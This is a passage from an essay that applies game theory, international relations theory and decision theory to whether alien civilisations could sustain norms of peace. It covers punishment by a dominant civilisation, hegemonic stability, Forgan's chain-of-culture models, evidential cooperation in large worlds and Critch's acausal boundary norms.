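In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners belong to the Mafia. A district attorney offers them the usual bargain, under which each would ordinarily do better by confessing. But the Mafia murders informers, so each does better by keeping silent, whatever the other does. The attorney's offer is the same and the prisoners need not have any scruples, but their organisation has changed the payoffs so that they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

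A dominant civilisation could do the same by punishing anyone who strikes. Let f be the expected penalty, which is the loss from punishment multiplied by its probability. Attacking is now worth 8 − f − 6r, where r is the chance of being attacked, and the critical value of r rises from 2/24 to (2 + f)/24. An expected penalty of 10 raises it from 1/12 to 1/2. An expected penalty above 22 makes attacking the worse choice even for a civilisation that is certain its neighbour will attack.

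This rule punishes self-defence as well as aggression. If the enforcer excuses a civilisation whose neighbour also attacked, the penalty lowers only T, and the critical chance is (2 + f)/(24 + f).

| Expected penalty | Critical chance if every striker pays | Critical chance if the enforcer excuses self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 29% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 22 | 100% | 52% |
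| 100 | Attack is never best | 82% |

Under the fairer rule, no penalty is large enough to remove the trap completely, because two civilisations that attack each other at the same moment each have the other's attack as an excuse. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium. The harsher rule can remove that equilibrium, but only by requiring a civilisation to wait for an attack it knows is coming.

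Even the harsher rule may be impossible to enforce fully. If −20 stands for extinction, the enforcer can do nothing worse to an attacker than the attacker's neighbour could. If the enforcer destroys any striker with probability v, the critical chance is (2 + 28v)/(24 + 6v), which is about 59 per cent when v is one half and reaches 100 per cent only when punishment is certain. A civilisation that will surely die if it waits has nothing to lose by striking, so punishment deters it much less than one that only fears an attack.

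Norms can also change payoffs if members come to dislike breaking them. Keohane imagines a purely selfish player paired with one who would feel tormented by guilt after defecting. The ethical player cooperates, the selfish one defects, and neither has reason to change. If a dominant civilisation taught restraint to only some of its neighbours, the others might exploit them.

A more basic objection to relying on punishment is that it can enforce a bad rule as easily as a good one. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson showed that if members of a group punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish, almost any behaviour can become stable, whether or not it benefits the group.

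In the assurance game, enforcing war takes a much smaller penalty than enforcing peace. If a dominant civilisation believes the Dark Forest argument and penalises anyone who spares a neighbour, an expected penalty of slightly more than 2 makes attack the best reply even to a peaceful neighbour, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Removing mutual attack as an equilibrium takes an expected penalty on attackers of more than 22. These thresholds equal the two losses that create the trap. Knowing that a galaxy has a dominant civilisation is therefore no reason to expect peace there without some idea of that civilisation's norms.

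### Making one equilibrium the expected one

When nobody can punish either of them, two civilisations may each know that the other prefers peace but not whether the other expects restraint or attack. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and a leader that everyone can see may solve it.

*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) models a society in which each agent lives for two periods and plays a coordination game with members of the generations before and after it. Agents have only unclear private information about how their elders behaved. If they give enough weight to the past, history fully determines their behaviour. A society that starts with little cooperation stays that way, because each agent interprets ambiguous evidence in light of the bad record. But everyone who comes later can see what a few prominent agents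 did. A prominent agent may cooperate despite a bad history because its successors will see this, know that others have seen it too, and expect one another to cooperate.

The payoffs of the assurance game can be used to estimate when such leadership would be worthwhile. Suppose that a prominent civilisation deals first with an old neighbour that is certain to attack, and then with a newcomer that will copy whatever it saw the prominent civilisation do. Let λ be the weight that the prominent civilisation gives to the later encounter. Attacking brings it 2 each time. Holding back brings −20 the first time and 10 the second, a weighted average of −20(1 − λ) + 10λ, which is better than 2 only if λ is above 73 per cent. An ordinary civilisation might not survive until the second encounter. If a dominant one is strong enough that an attack would leave it with 0 instead of −20, holding back is better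 whenever λ is above 20 per cent. Strength can thus help a civilisation to lead even if it never punishes anyone, because it loses less if it is attacked while holding back.

A leader's example is not enough if each witness doubts that its neighbour saw it. Suppose that civilisations which know of the example hold back and all others attack. A civilisation that knows of it should then hold back only if there is at least an 11 in 12 chance that its neighbour knows too. VoxEU's *How cooperation evolves*, which explains Acemoglu and Jackson's work for a general audience, similarly argues that a public amnesty for past wrongs can move a society towards cooperation, but only if people widely understand and believe it, and so expect others to behave differently.

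*The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies* (Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval, 2026) reports an experiment in which appointed leaders were very effective at coordinating expectations and moving groups with mixed preferences to a more efficient norm. How soon the norm changed depended on whether leaders put their own preferences or the majority's first. It is mildly encouraging that the leaders were appointed, since a dominant civilisation would not be elected either. But civilisations can't assume that they are all part of the same interaction, as people in a laboratory experiment can.

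### How many peaceful civilisations would be enough?

Norms can also change without a leader, if enough ordinary members refuse to follow the old one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and gave it a name. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

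In groups with less than 25 per cent confederates, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In groups with 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players adopted it. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single confederate.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose whichever name would have served them best in about their last twelve meetings. If confederates make up a quarter of the group, roughly one person in 70 will by chance have met the new name in most of those meetings, compared with about one in 1,500 if confederates make up 15 per cent. Each convert makes everybody else slightly more likely to meet the new name, so the larger minority can start a cascade, while the smaller one makes almost no progress. The language models that switched conventions in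 Ashery and colleagues' experiment also did so once a committed minority was large enough.

A quarter of the galaxy would probably not be enough to convert the rest to peace. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and their players had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others were using it. In that game, a player should switch as soon as more than half of its partners have done so. In the assurance game, a civilisation surrounded by attackers should switch to restraint only when more than 11 in 12 of those it meets hold back. A committed minority of 25 per cent would change nobody's best reply, and its members would probably not last long. Committed attackers need only exceed 1 in 12 to turn a peaceful population to war.

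Punishment can reverse these odds. If a dominant civilisation imposes an expected penalty of 18 on every striker, the critical chance of attack rises to 20/24, so restraint becomes the best reply once one civilisation in six holds back. This makes the peaceful equilibrium far easier to reach, although the penalty is too small to make it the only equilibrium. A dominant civilisation may therefore do more good by combining moderate penalties with a visible group of peaceful allies than by relying on either alone.

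### When the threat of retaliation is enough

All these calculations concern a single encounter. If the same players meet repeatedly, they may be able to enforce restraint without a dominant civilisation. The main result, the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players in a game that repeats with no known end can sustain any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the others could limit it to.

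Take a prisoner's dilemma in which an easy victory is worth 12 instead of 8, so that T = 12, R = 10, P = 2 and S = −20. Each civilisation holds back until the other attacks and then attacks for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim. Let δ be the value now of receiving 1 in the next round. Continued peace is worth 10/(1 − δ), while an attack brings 12 at once and 2 in every later round, or 12 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when

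δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/10 = 0.2.

A civilisation needs very little patience to keep the peace with one that plays grim, meaning it cooperates until it is attacked and then always attacks. More patience also makes it safer to start peacefully with a stranger. If δ, the weight each civilisation gives to the next round relative to the current one, is 0.9, a grim player gets a total of 100 against another grim player and −2 against a civilisation that always attacks. A civilisation that always attacks gets 30 and 20 against the same two opponents. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which playing grim is better unless the chance that the stranger always attacks is above 76 per cent.

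However, the theorem shows only that peace can be an equilibrium. Permanent mutual attack is also an equilibrium at every level of patience, and so are arrangements in which one side gives up most of the gains to avoid something worse.

The peace also depends on the victim surviving to retaliate. If the first strike is final, the attacker gets 12 and then lives without that neighbour, with each later round worth y. Peace then requires δ(12 − y) ≥ 2. If something else still makes the attacker suffer and y is 2, a δ of 0.2 is enough, as before. If the attacker is only slightly worse off alone and y is 9, δ must be at least two thirds. If life alone is as good as life at peace, y is 10 and no δ below 1 meets the condition, so even a very patient attacker will strike.

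Patience can even make war more likely. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) models two rivals who can divide a prize in every period, but must each keep paying for arms to protect their share. A war destroys part of one period's prize and eliminates the loser, so the winner never needs to arm again. Suppose the prize is 100, the two sides together spend 20 per period on arms, and a war would destroy 40. War saves future arms spending worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the present value of one unit received next period. The two sides can find a division that both prefer to war only if this saving is at most 40, which requires δ to be at most two thirds. More patient rivals fight because they give more weight to the future arms spending that a victory would save.

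McBride and Skaperdas also tested this on people, who chose between a certain settlement and a risky conflict. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. This counts against the hope that very old civilisations would be peaceful because they think far ahead. In this model, a dominant civilisation could help by making the weapons unnecessary. If its protection let the rivals cut their arms spending from 20 to 2, they could settle at any δ up to about 0.95.

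### Punishment by those who were not attacked

Others can retaliate on behalf of a victim that has been killed. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the folk theorem to games in which players keep changing partners and others sanction anyone who cheats one partner.

Kandori showed that this can work even if players know nothing except what has happened to them. A player that has been cheated starts to cheat every later partner, those partners do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the original offender. In a community of a thousand that pairs up at random, one cheat would turn more than half the members into cheats within nine further rounds and nearly all of them within twelve. The prospect of losing all future cooperation deters players from cheating in the first place. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe these contagion strategies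 as a way to support cooperation in large groups, where information about past behaviour is limited. Small groups whose members can observe one another can exclude or punish the offender instead.

Contagion looks like a poor way to keep the peace between civilisations. A single accident could start a general war. A strike that left no survivors would also go unanswered, because only the victim would have known about it.

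Kandori's other mechanism fits better. Each player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to fixed rules when the player misbehaves. With labels, a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if its members are patient enough. In the example where the first strike is final, suppose an attacker gets 10 a round living at peace with the remaining civilisations, but only 2 if they learn what it did and treat it as an outlaw. If they learn with probability w, later rounds are worth 10 − 8w on average, and restraint requires δ ≥ 2/(2 + 8w). Certain exposure brings the requirement back to 0.2, and even a one in four chance of exposure brings it to 0.5.

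Someone has to observe attacks and keep each civilisation's label up to date, and the others have to believe those reports. A dominant civilisation with good telescopes might be more useful for keeping these records than for policing. But it could also give an innocent neighbour a bad label, and the community would then punish that neighbour as effectively as it would a real attacker.

### What dominant states have done on Earth

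Enforcing a norm takes effort or resources, and those who leave the work to others still benefit. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, so cooperators who never punish can exploit them. One of their solutions is a slight tendency to copy the majority, which can sustain the willingness to punish because punishers rarely have to act, and so lose very little, when nearly everyone obeys the rule.

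A dominant power may gain enough from order to maintain it alone. Suppose keeping the peace takes 30 units of resources and produces 100 units of benefit in total. A power that receives 40 per cent of the benefit will keep the peace even if nobody helps, while one that receives 1 per cent will not. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why groups often fail to act in their common interest.

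Hegemonic stability theory applies this idea to states. It holds that trade and finance are open and orderly when one state is dominant, as Britain was in the later nineteenth century and the United States was in the middle of the twentieth, and become disorderly when that state declines. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to.

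The political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes two theories under this name, a benevolent one in which the leader provides order and everyone benefits, and a coercive one in which the leader forces the others to contribute. Both assume that order is a public good and that the smaller states cannot organise to provide it themselves. If they can, a leader's decline may even improve matters. In the numerical example, the power with 40 per cent might decline until it and two others each receive 20 per cent of the benefit. None of them would contribute the full 30 alone, but each gains 10 if all three contribute equally. They might still fail to agree, since each would like the other two to contribute. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's argument that decline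 may improve matters was faulty, but supported the same conclusion with a different model.

Keohane also accepts that a dominant state can help create cooperation by rewarding states that take part and punishing those that do not. But he denies that cooperation requires a dominant state. A small number of states that deal with each other constantly and watch each other closely can supply the same rewards and punishments. They maintain a regime, which he and other scholars define as a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures "around which actors' expectations converge". In game theory terms, a regime solves the problem of equilibrium selection. Keohane argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so one that a dominant state founded may continue after that state has lost its lead.

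This is at best suggestive evidence about civilisations. The theory generalises from two cases, and Keohane noted in 1982 that historians and political scientists were starting to question whether one of them, Britain, had really been dominant. The theory was also mostly about trade and money, where a government that finds its partners cheating can stop cooperating and try something else, an option the victim of a successful first strike would not have. The history does support the modest claim that a powerful state can set expectations that others then find useful to keep.

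### Rules that the strong do not follow

A civilisation that could punish all the others would itself be hard to punish. It might forbid attacks but still attack others whenever it liked. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, ask why anyone in that position would agree to follow their own rules.

In their model, everyone can make an effort that is a burden to them but benefits society. The prospect of future cooperation, which shirkers lose, encourages effort. So does physical punishment, which at first applies only to ordinary members and not to the elite. Let B be the benefit each member receives per period from everyone's efforts, and p the punishment for shirking. If shirkers lose all later benefits, the most effort an ordinary member will find worthwhile is δB + (1 − δ)p. For a member of the elite, it is only δB.

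If the elite submits to the same punishment as ordinary members, it has to work harder. This raises B, the value of cooperation to everyone, so ordinary members work harder too. The elite gains if ordinary members' extra effort is worth more to it than the privileges it gives up. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical examples are ancient Athens, nineteenth-century Britain and Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Japan's leaders introduced elements of legal equality without much pressure from below, because they wanted to mobilise the country for defence and economic development.

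Their model also predicts that an elite is more likely to bind itself when it can inflict only limited punishments, because it then depends more on willing cooperation. This weakens the case for expecting a benevolent dominant civilisation, since one with overwhelming weapons would have the least reason to accept its own rules. It might still accept them if it wanted something that is hard to obtain by force, such as information. Lane suggests that advanced civilisations value information from their neighbours, and frightened neighbours would hide what they knew.

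If the dominant civilisation exempts itself from its norm, the norm can still bring peace among the others. They would have less reason to fear one another but just as much reason to hide from the enforcer. They may also have little choice about joining such an order. Keohane describes how the United States limited Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil during and just after the Second World War, so Britain had more to lose by resisting American plans for the world economy. Britain consented to those plans, though some of the British who accepted them saw them as a painful necessity.

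### Peace inside a bloc

In hegemonic stability theory, order benefits everyone, whether or not they help to provide it. Keohane points out that real regimes often restrict their benefits to members. For example, only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and only members of the International Energy Agency have a right to oil under its emergency scheme. This gives outsiders a good reason to join and keep the rules. It also means that a regime can greatly benefit its members while harming everyone else, and Keohane notes that some regimes, such as cartels and alliances, exist specifically to disadvantage outsiders.

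A dominant civilisation could limit its protection in the same way. Suppose it imposes an expected penalty of 10 for attacking a member of its bloc and nothing for attacking an outsider. Two members that each see a 20 per cent risk of attack from the other should hold back, because the critical chance between them is 50 per cent. A member that sees the same risk from an outsider should attack, because the critical chance there is still 8 per cent. The outsider can work this out, and if it expects the member to attack, even the penalty of 10 for attacking a member will not deter it.

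People can keep peace within their own group while fighting outsiders for generations, as the Iroquois nations did. A newly detected civilisation belongs to no bloc, so the other species' norms would protect it only if they covered strangers, however long those species had lived in peace with each other.

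## Could one civilisation's norms reach the others, and would they last?

A norm that covers strangers protects a newly detected civilisation only if its neighbours have adopted it, and those neighbours may live tens of thousands of light years from the civilisation that started the norm. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) examines how one civilisation might still influence all the others. The first civilisation in the galaxy might be alone for so long that it could set the culture of every later one.

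Hair assumed that the arrival times of civilisations follow a bell curve. Few arrive early, so the gaps between the first arrivals are long. In his simulations, the first civilisation could have the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. It could then steer the others towards a common culture as they appeared.

Astronomers are interested in whether norms could spread and last because of the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973 to explain why nobody has detected aliens. On this view, other civilisations know about Earth and have agreed to leave it alone. A single message or spacecraft from any of them would end the arrangement, so the hypothesis works only if almost nobody breaks the norm.

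### When the signal comes too late

Influence cannot travel faster than light, and in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, Forgan (2011) argued that this undermines Hair's idea. He counted a civilisation as having arrived when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. For two civilisations that arrive one after the other, he defined

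H = c²Δt² − d²,

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between their arrivals and d is the distance between them. If H is positive, the earlier civilisation's signals can reach the later one before it is able to receive them, so it will hear about existing norms as soon as it starts listening. If H is negative, the later civilisation has time to develop its own customs about strangers.

Suppose that two civilisations are 10,000 light years apart and the second arrives 6,000 years after the first. In light years and years, c is 1, so H is 36 million − 100 million = −64 million. The first civilisation's earliest signal arrives 4,000 years too late. If the second had arrived 50,000 years after the first, H would be 2,400 million and the signal would arrive 40,000 years early. (Forgan uses the square root of H to measure this head start, which would give about 49,000 years and is too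 generous.)

Forgan imagined a "chain of culture" in which each civilisation passes its norms to the next. In one model, he scattered up to 10,000 civilisations around a ring between 23,000 and 29,000 light years from the galactic centre, with no connection between where and when they arose. The chain broke repeatedly. In a more detailed simulation of the galaxy's stars and planets, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 runs even when complex life was rare, and it held up less well when life was common.

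The chain may break less often than these results suggest, because some of the values of H in the paper don't match the speed of light in the units Forgan used. A rough calculation with the correct speed suggests that in a ring of 10,000 civilisations that arrived over several billion years, about 6 per cent of the links, or some 600, would break. With only 100 civilisations over the same period, the whole chain would hold about 94 times in 100. Hair's idea is therefore much more plausible for a galaxy with few civilisations than for one with many.

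A broken link also matters less if the first civilisation is still transmitting, because it can reach later civilisations directly. But the first civilisation would then have to last for a very long time.

### One club or several cliques

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) added lifetimes to the model. He placed civilisations between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre (about 20,000 to 33,000 light years) and drew their arrival times and lifetimes from bell curves. The first to arrive leads a group. A later civilisation joins the group if the leader's signal can reach it before it arises and both last long enough to communicate. The earliest civilisation left over then leads a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to a group. Forgan ran the model 30 times for each setting.

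When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival times had a standard deviation of 1 million years, populations of more than 1,000 settled into about three groups. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, each civilisation remained its own group until the population exceeded 300.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from Hair's argument, since a wide spread of arrival times gives the first civilisation a long head start. But a civilisation that dies out after 100,000 years gains no influence from a head start of 300 million years. Hair's argument holds only if the first civilisation survives or has successors that carry on its norms.

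In Forgan's model, a single group forms only if there are many civilisations, they last a long time and they arrive close together. The paper is inconsistent about how long they must last. For a population of 500, its results give a minimum average lifetime of around 250,000 years, while its conclusion gives more than 1 million and its abstract several million. The grouping rule favours the largest figure, because the first civilisation can lead everyone only if it lasts almost until the final arrival, and 500 arrivals with a standard deviation of 1 million years typically span about 6 million years. If the standard deviation were 100 million years, the leader would have to last for about 600 million.

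Forgan thinks it unlikely that so many civilisations would arise so close together in time, because something would have to synchronise evolution on planets across the galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts might do this by sterilising many planets at once, but they reach no more than a few kiloparsecs.

His model also favours the founder by assuming that any civilisation that hears an older one's signal will share its culture. People often hear about foreign customs without adopting them, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that a message between stars could be understood. The founder would also have to broadcast for millions of years, which would be dangerous if the Dark Forest argument is right. If every civilisation hid, none could spread a norm by radio, even a norm that would make hiding unnecessary.

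### Would everyone keep the same silence?

The zoo hypothesis still has supporters. In 2024 Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Astronomy* that the absence of any sign of alien technology leaves two main possibilities: either there are no other technological civilisations in the galaxy, or they are hiding from us. If this is right and the galaxy is inhabited, those civilisations already follow a remarkably effective norm of concealment.

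Forgan's results make a galaxy-wide ban on contacting Earth hard to explain. If Earth is a late arrival in a crowded galaxy, several groups of civilisations may know about it, and one group's ban does not bind the others. He doesn't rule out the zoo hypothesis, since Earth might lie in a region where one cautious group is in charge. But he concludes that if the whole galaxy does follow one rule, some groups most likely imposed it on others by political or military means.

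The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) reviews several reasons civilisations might be silent without having agreed to be. They may have merged into their surroundings, as the novelist Stanisław Lem suggested in 1964, or be hiding out of fear. They may also be dormant, waiting billions of years for the universe to cool so that their computers will run more efficiently. If many civilisations are quiet for reasons like these, a silent sky is weaker evidence for a shared norm than it would be if the only possible explanations were a zoo and an empty galaxy.

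The essay also discusses a motive that could lead separate civilisations to the same rule. The futurist John Smart argues that messages from an advanced civilisation would make the recipients develop along similar lines, and so destroy the variety of ideas that everyone could later learn from. A civilisation that accepted this argument would stay silent without a treaty. But every civilisation would have to accept the argument, and expansionist ones have an obvious reason to reject it.

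### Norms that change on the way

Even a norm that reaches every civilisation may change along the way. If civilisations pass it on one after another, each with a 99 per cent chance of passing it on unchanged, the chance that the original norm survives 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Direct broadcasts from the founder would avoid these copying errors, but the founder's own norms may also change. A civilisation 10,000 light years from the founder receives rules that are 10,000 years old, and if it breaks them, the founder's complaint cannot arrive until at least 20,000 years later.

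The same delay weakens punishment. To a civilisation that discounts the future by 0.01 per cent a year, a penalty of 100 that arrives 20,000 years later deters only as much as an immediate penalty of about 13.5. At 1 per cent a year, it has almost no deterrent effect. A dominant civilisation could station enforcers closer to possible offenders, but these would be colonies with long histories of their own, and their norms could drift too.

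Forgan expects groups to change from within as well. New members bring new ideas, so a growing group may change faster than an isolated one. A group that once took its treaties seriously may abandon them when its environment threatens its way of life. A dormant civilisation might wake to find that its neighbours no longer share the norms it has kept.

Distance also limits what a norm can cover. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that civilisations could verify each other's conduct only where their territories meet. A ban on sending warships across a border might therefore work, but a ban on building them deep inside one's own territory might not. According to the essay, unions would probably be either small, covering a few star systems, or large, with simple rules that remain stable for a very long time. "Do not strike first" is a simple rule, but it may not reassure a civilisation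 that fears a hidden weapon.

When two groups with different norms meet, one may force its rules on the other, or they may agree to differ. Forgan mentions both possibilities, but his model does not show which is more likely. If the stronger group could impose its rule with negligible loss to itself, the essay would call the result domination rather than a norm. It reserves "norm" for standards that several parties expect one another to keep. The distinction matters for how long the peace would last, because rules that only the stronger side wants are likely to end when its advantage does. Rules that both sides find useful may outlast that advantage, as Keohane argued of the institutions that dominant states create.

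Two peaceful groups of civilisations might be more dangerous to each other than two isolated civilisations. If each group protects only its own members, a clash between one member from each could draw in all the others.

### Cooperating with someone you will never meet

All these difficulties come from sending a norm across space. Some philosophers and computer scientists think distant civilisations could share a norm without sending anything, because minds that reason alike might arrive at it separately.

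*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without consulting each other. Anyone who replies C earns each of the others $2, and anyone who replies D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone chooses C but only $5 if everyone chooses D. Yet a player is always $5 better off choosing D, whatever the others do, so this is a twenty-player prisoner's dilemma.

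Now suppose the players know that they think alike. A player who chooses C then has some evidence that the others will too. If choosing C rather than D raises the probability that each of the other nineteen chooses C by x, the player's expected gain from them is 19 × 2 × x = 38x dollars. This is more than the $5 given up when x is above about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

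Oesterheld applies it to the universe as a whole in a few steps:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a huge number of intelligent agents who will never meet.
2. Some of them think about problems like this one in much the same way, although they want different things.
3. Each can sometimes do a lot for what another values at little expense to itself.
4. An agent that does so has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, including some who can help it.
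5. Such agents should therefore take each other's values into account.

Large numbers matter because the correlation with any single stranger may be tiny. If a billion agents are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate when one agent does, that agent can expect 10 million more to cooperate if it does. The argument would still hold if thousands of times as many agents ignored it and benefited for free. Researchers, including Nguyen and Aldred (2024) in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

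The argument requires evidential decision theory, or one of several newer theories that also take account of what a choice reveals. Causal decision theory recommends defection. Someone who follows it might commit today to cooperating with copies of themselves made tomorrow, since the commitment would affect what the copies do. They would have no reason to cooperate with distant strangers who already exist. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30 per cent took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20 per cent took the other side. Experiments can't settle the matter, because the two theories differ on what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

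In first contact, peace could be easier if the two civilisations' choices are correlated. In the assurance game with payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and −20, a civilisation whose choice is independent of its neighbour's should hold back only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that the neighbour will too. Now suppose the two think alike, so that if one attacks, there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is holding back. Attacking is then worth 2.6 on average, so holding back is better if it comes with a chance of about 75 per cent or more that the neighbour does the same.

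But this may not help much. In Oesterheld's argument, strangers who reason differently do no harm beyond failing to return the help they receive. A neighbour that reasons differently could launch a fatal attack, and billions of like-minded civilisations elsewhere would not prevent it.

Evidence about the other player also weakens the argument. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts people's replies to such letters almost perfectly, and who tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will choose D. The player's own choice then reveals almost nothing new about the others. Similarly, a civilisation that has watched its neighbour for centuries will learn more from the neighbour's record than from its own decision. Oesterheld thinks this kind of reasoning has few uses between people on Earth, who are few and can usually reward and punish each other directly. The Center on Long-Term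 Risk has supported research on the subject, but its *Overview* of that research says the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

### What would distant minds want?

Knowing what others want helps agents cooperate, and one condition of Oesterheld's argument is that their values can be known. The other conditions are that agents care about the state of the world as well as their own conduct, care about distant places, and can help each other, and that helping leaves everyone better off.

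We know nothing directly about the values of distant civilisations. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values, which could at least support an educated guess. He considers the objection that such guesses will always be too uncertain, so in practice everyone should serve only their own values. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth want many different things, so nobody has good reason to think their own wishes are unusually widespread in the universe.

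This shows that ignorance is no argument for favouring our own values, but we still don't know what anyone else's are. This is a serious problem if we want to give distant civilisations something they would like. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are easy to get wrong. For example, a future that met every human wish except the desire for variety might repeat one pleasant experience for ever. An alien who tried to please us could easily make a similar mistake.

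A norm against attack requires much less knowledge than a norm of generosity. A civilisation can guess that its neighbour doesn't want to be destroyed without knowing what else the neighbour values. So Oesterheld's conditions may be met for mutual restraint even if they are too demanding for generosity between distant minds.

### Norms that anyone could work out

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) tries to identify norms of this undemanding kind. ("Acausal" here means without physical influence between the parties.) Critch thinks civilisations would do better to reason about each other than to make deals by simulating each other, as writers on the subject often imagine. If two civilisations simulated each other, each simulation would have to contain another, without end. He also thinks civilisations should ask what civilisations in general would accept, rather than make a separate deal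 with each one. He compares this to what moral philosophers already do.

Reasoning about what others will conclude from reasoning about you may sound circular, but Critch points to a short theorem called Payor's lemma, a relative of the theorem by Löb that lets two DupocBots cooperate. Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm. Suppose it is provable that everyone will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The argument then runs as follows:

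1. If x has a proof, then "a proof of x would make x true" also has one, because an "if" statement holds whenever its conclusion does.
2. By the supposition, everyone then follows the norm, so x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have just proved that a proof of x would make x true.
4. This is the condition under which everyone follows the norm, so everyone does.

The logic is sound, but it works for any norm that civilisations are disposed to follow in this way, so Payor's lemma can support a norm without determining which one it is. If x were the statement that everyone attacks strangers, and civilisations had the corresponding disposition, the same steps would prove that everyone attacks.

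Critch suggests choosing norms about respecting boundaries because they are likely to be widespread. Cells have membranes, animals have skins, and states have borders. Any civilisation that thinks about living systems will notice that they depend on a separation between inside and outside, and can expect others to notice it too. The norm would be to cross a boundary only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth.

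One reader asked Critch why civilisations would settle on norms instead of combining all their values into a single goal. Critch replied that combining values also requires rules about boundaries. Without them, a civilisation could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share.

A reviewer whose response was published with the essay agrees that civilisations could reason about each other abstractly but doubts several of Critch's conclusions. Human moral philosophy probably contains biases peculiar to humans and to life on Earth. For all anyone knows, most civilisations might detest logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them. A powerful civilisation may feel too safe to need the goodwill of others, and it may not think the goodwill of humans matters. The reviewer also thinks Critch has offered little mathematics to show that boundaries are especially important, and that searching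 for proofs about real minds would be far too difficult.

Critch does not claim that everyone would obey such norms. He points out that humans often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that artificial minds would not discover and follow the norms automatically.

### Asking the whole galaxy

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch uses Schelling's focal points to ask which moral answers very different civilisations would converge on. He argues that if every intelligent being had to say whether killing is good or bad, without communicating, and they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer, they would say "bad". He reasons that norms that help civilisations survive and grow should be more common among the beings who answer, and that each of those beings can work this out.

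He thinks the answer is easier to guess in a larger group. If ten strangers who have lost contact in Paris try to meet, the Eiffel Tower is an even safer choice than it would be for two. People in the larger group are more confident about which meeting place is the most popular, so more of them bother to go, which makes the choice safer still.

The argument gives a reason to expect some agreement, but a civilisation in first contact has to predict what one particular neighbour will do. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 60 per cent chance of preferring restraint. In a group of 1,001, most will almost certainly prefer it, but any single neighbour still has a 40 per cent chance of preferring something else. That is far above the risk of about 8 per cent at which attack becomes the better choice in the assurance game. Critch's imagined beings agree more closely because they are all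 trying to give the same answer. A real civilisation deciding whether to strike may not have that aim. Critch distinguishes the two situations, and he does not claim that an action is good just because these beings would call it good.

One of his readers raised an objection that is especially relevant to contact between species. A civilisation might accept that "stealing is bad" is the answer everyone would give, but think the question wrongly combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If it had asked about them separately, it might expect the answer "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. Human history gives this objection some force, because many societies have forbidden killing at home and honoured it in war. So beings who all condemned killing in general might still disagree about killing strangers.

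### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, imagines something like a dominant civilisation whose influence extends beyond its physical reach. He calls it the cosmic host, meaning the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, artificial superintelligences, beings running our world as a simulation, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite and a host could exist in several ways.

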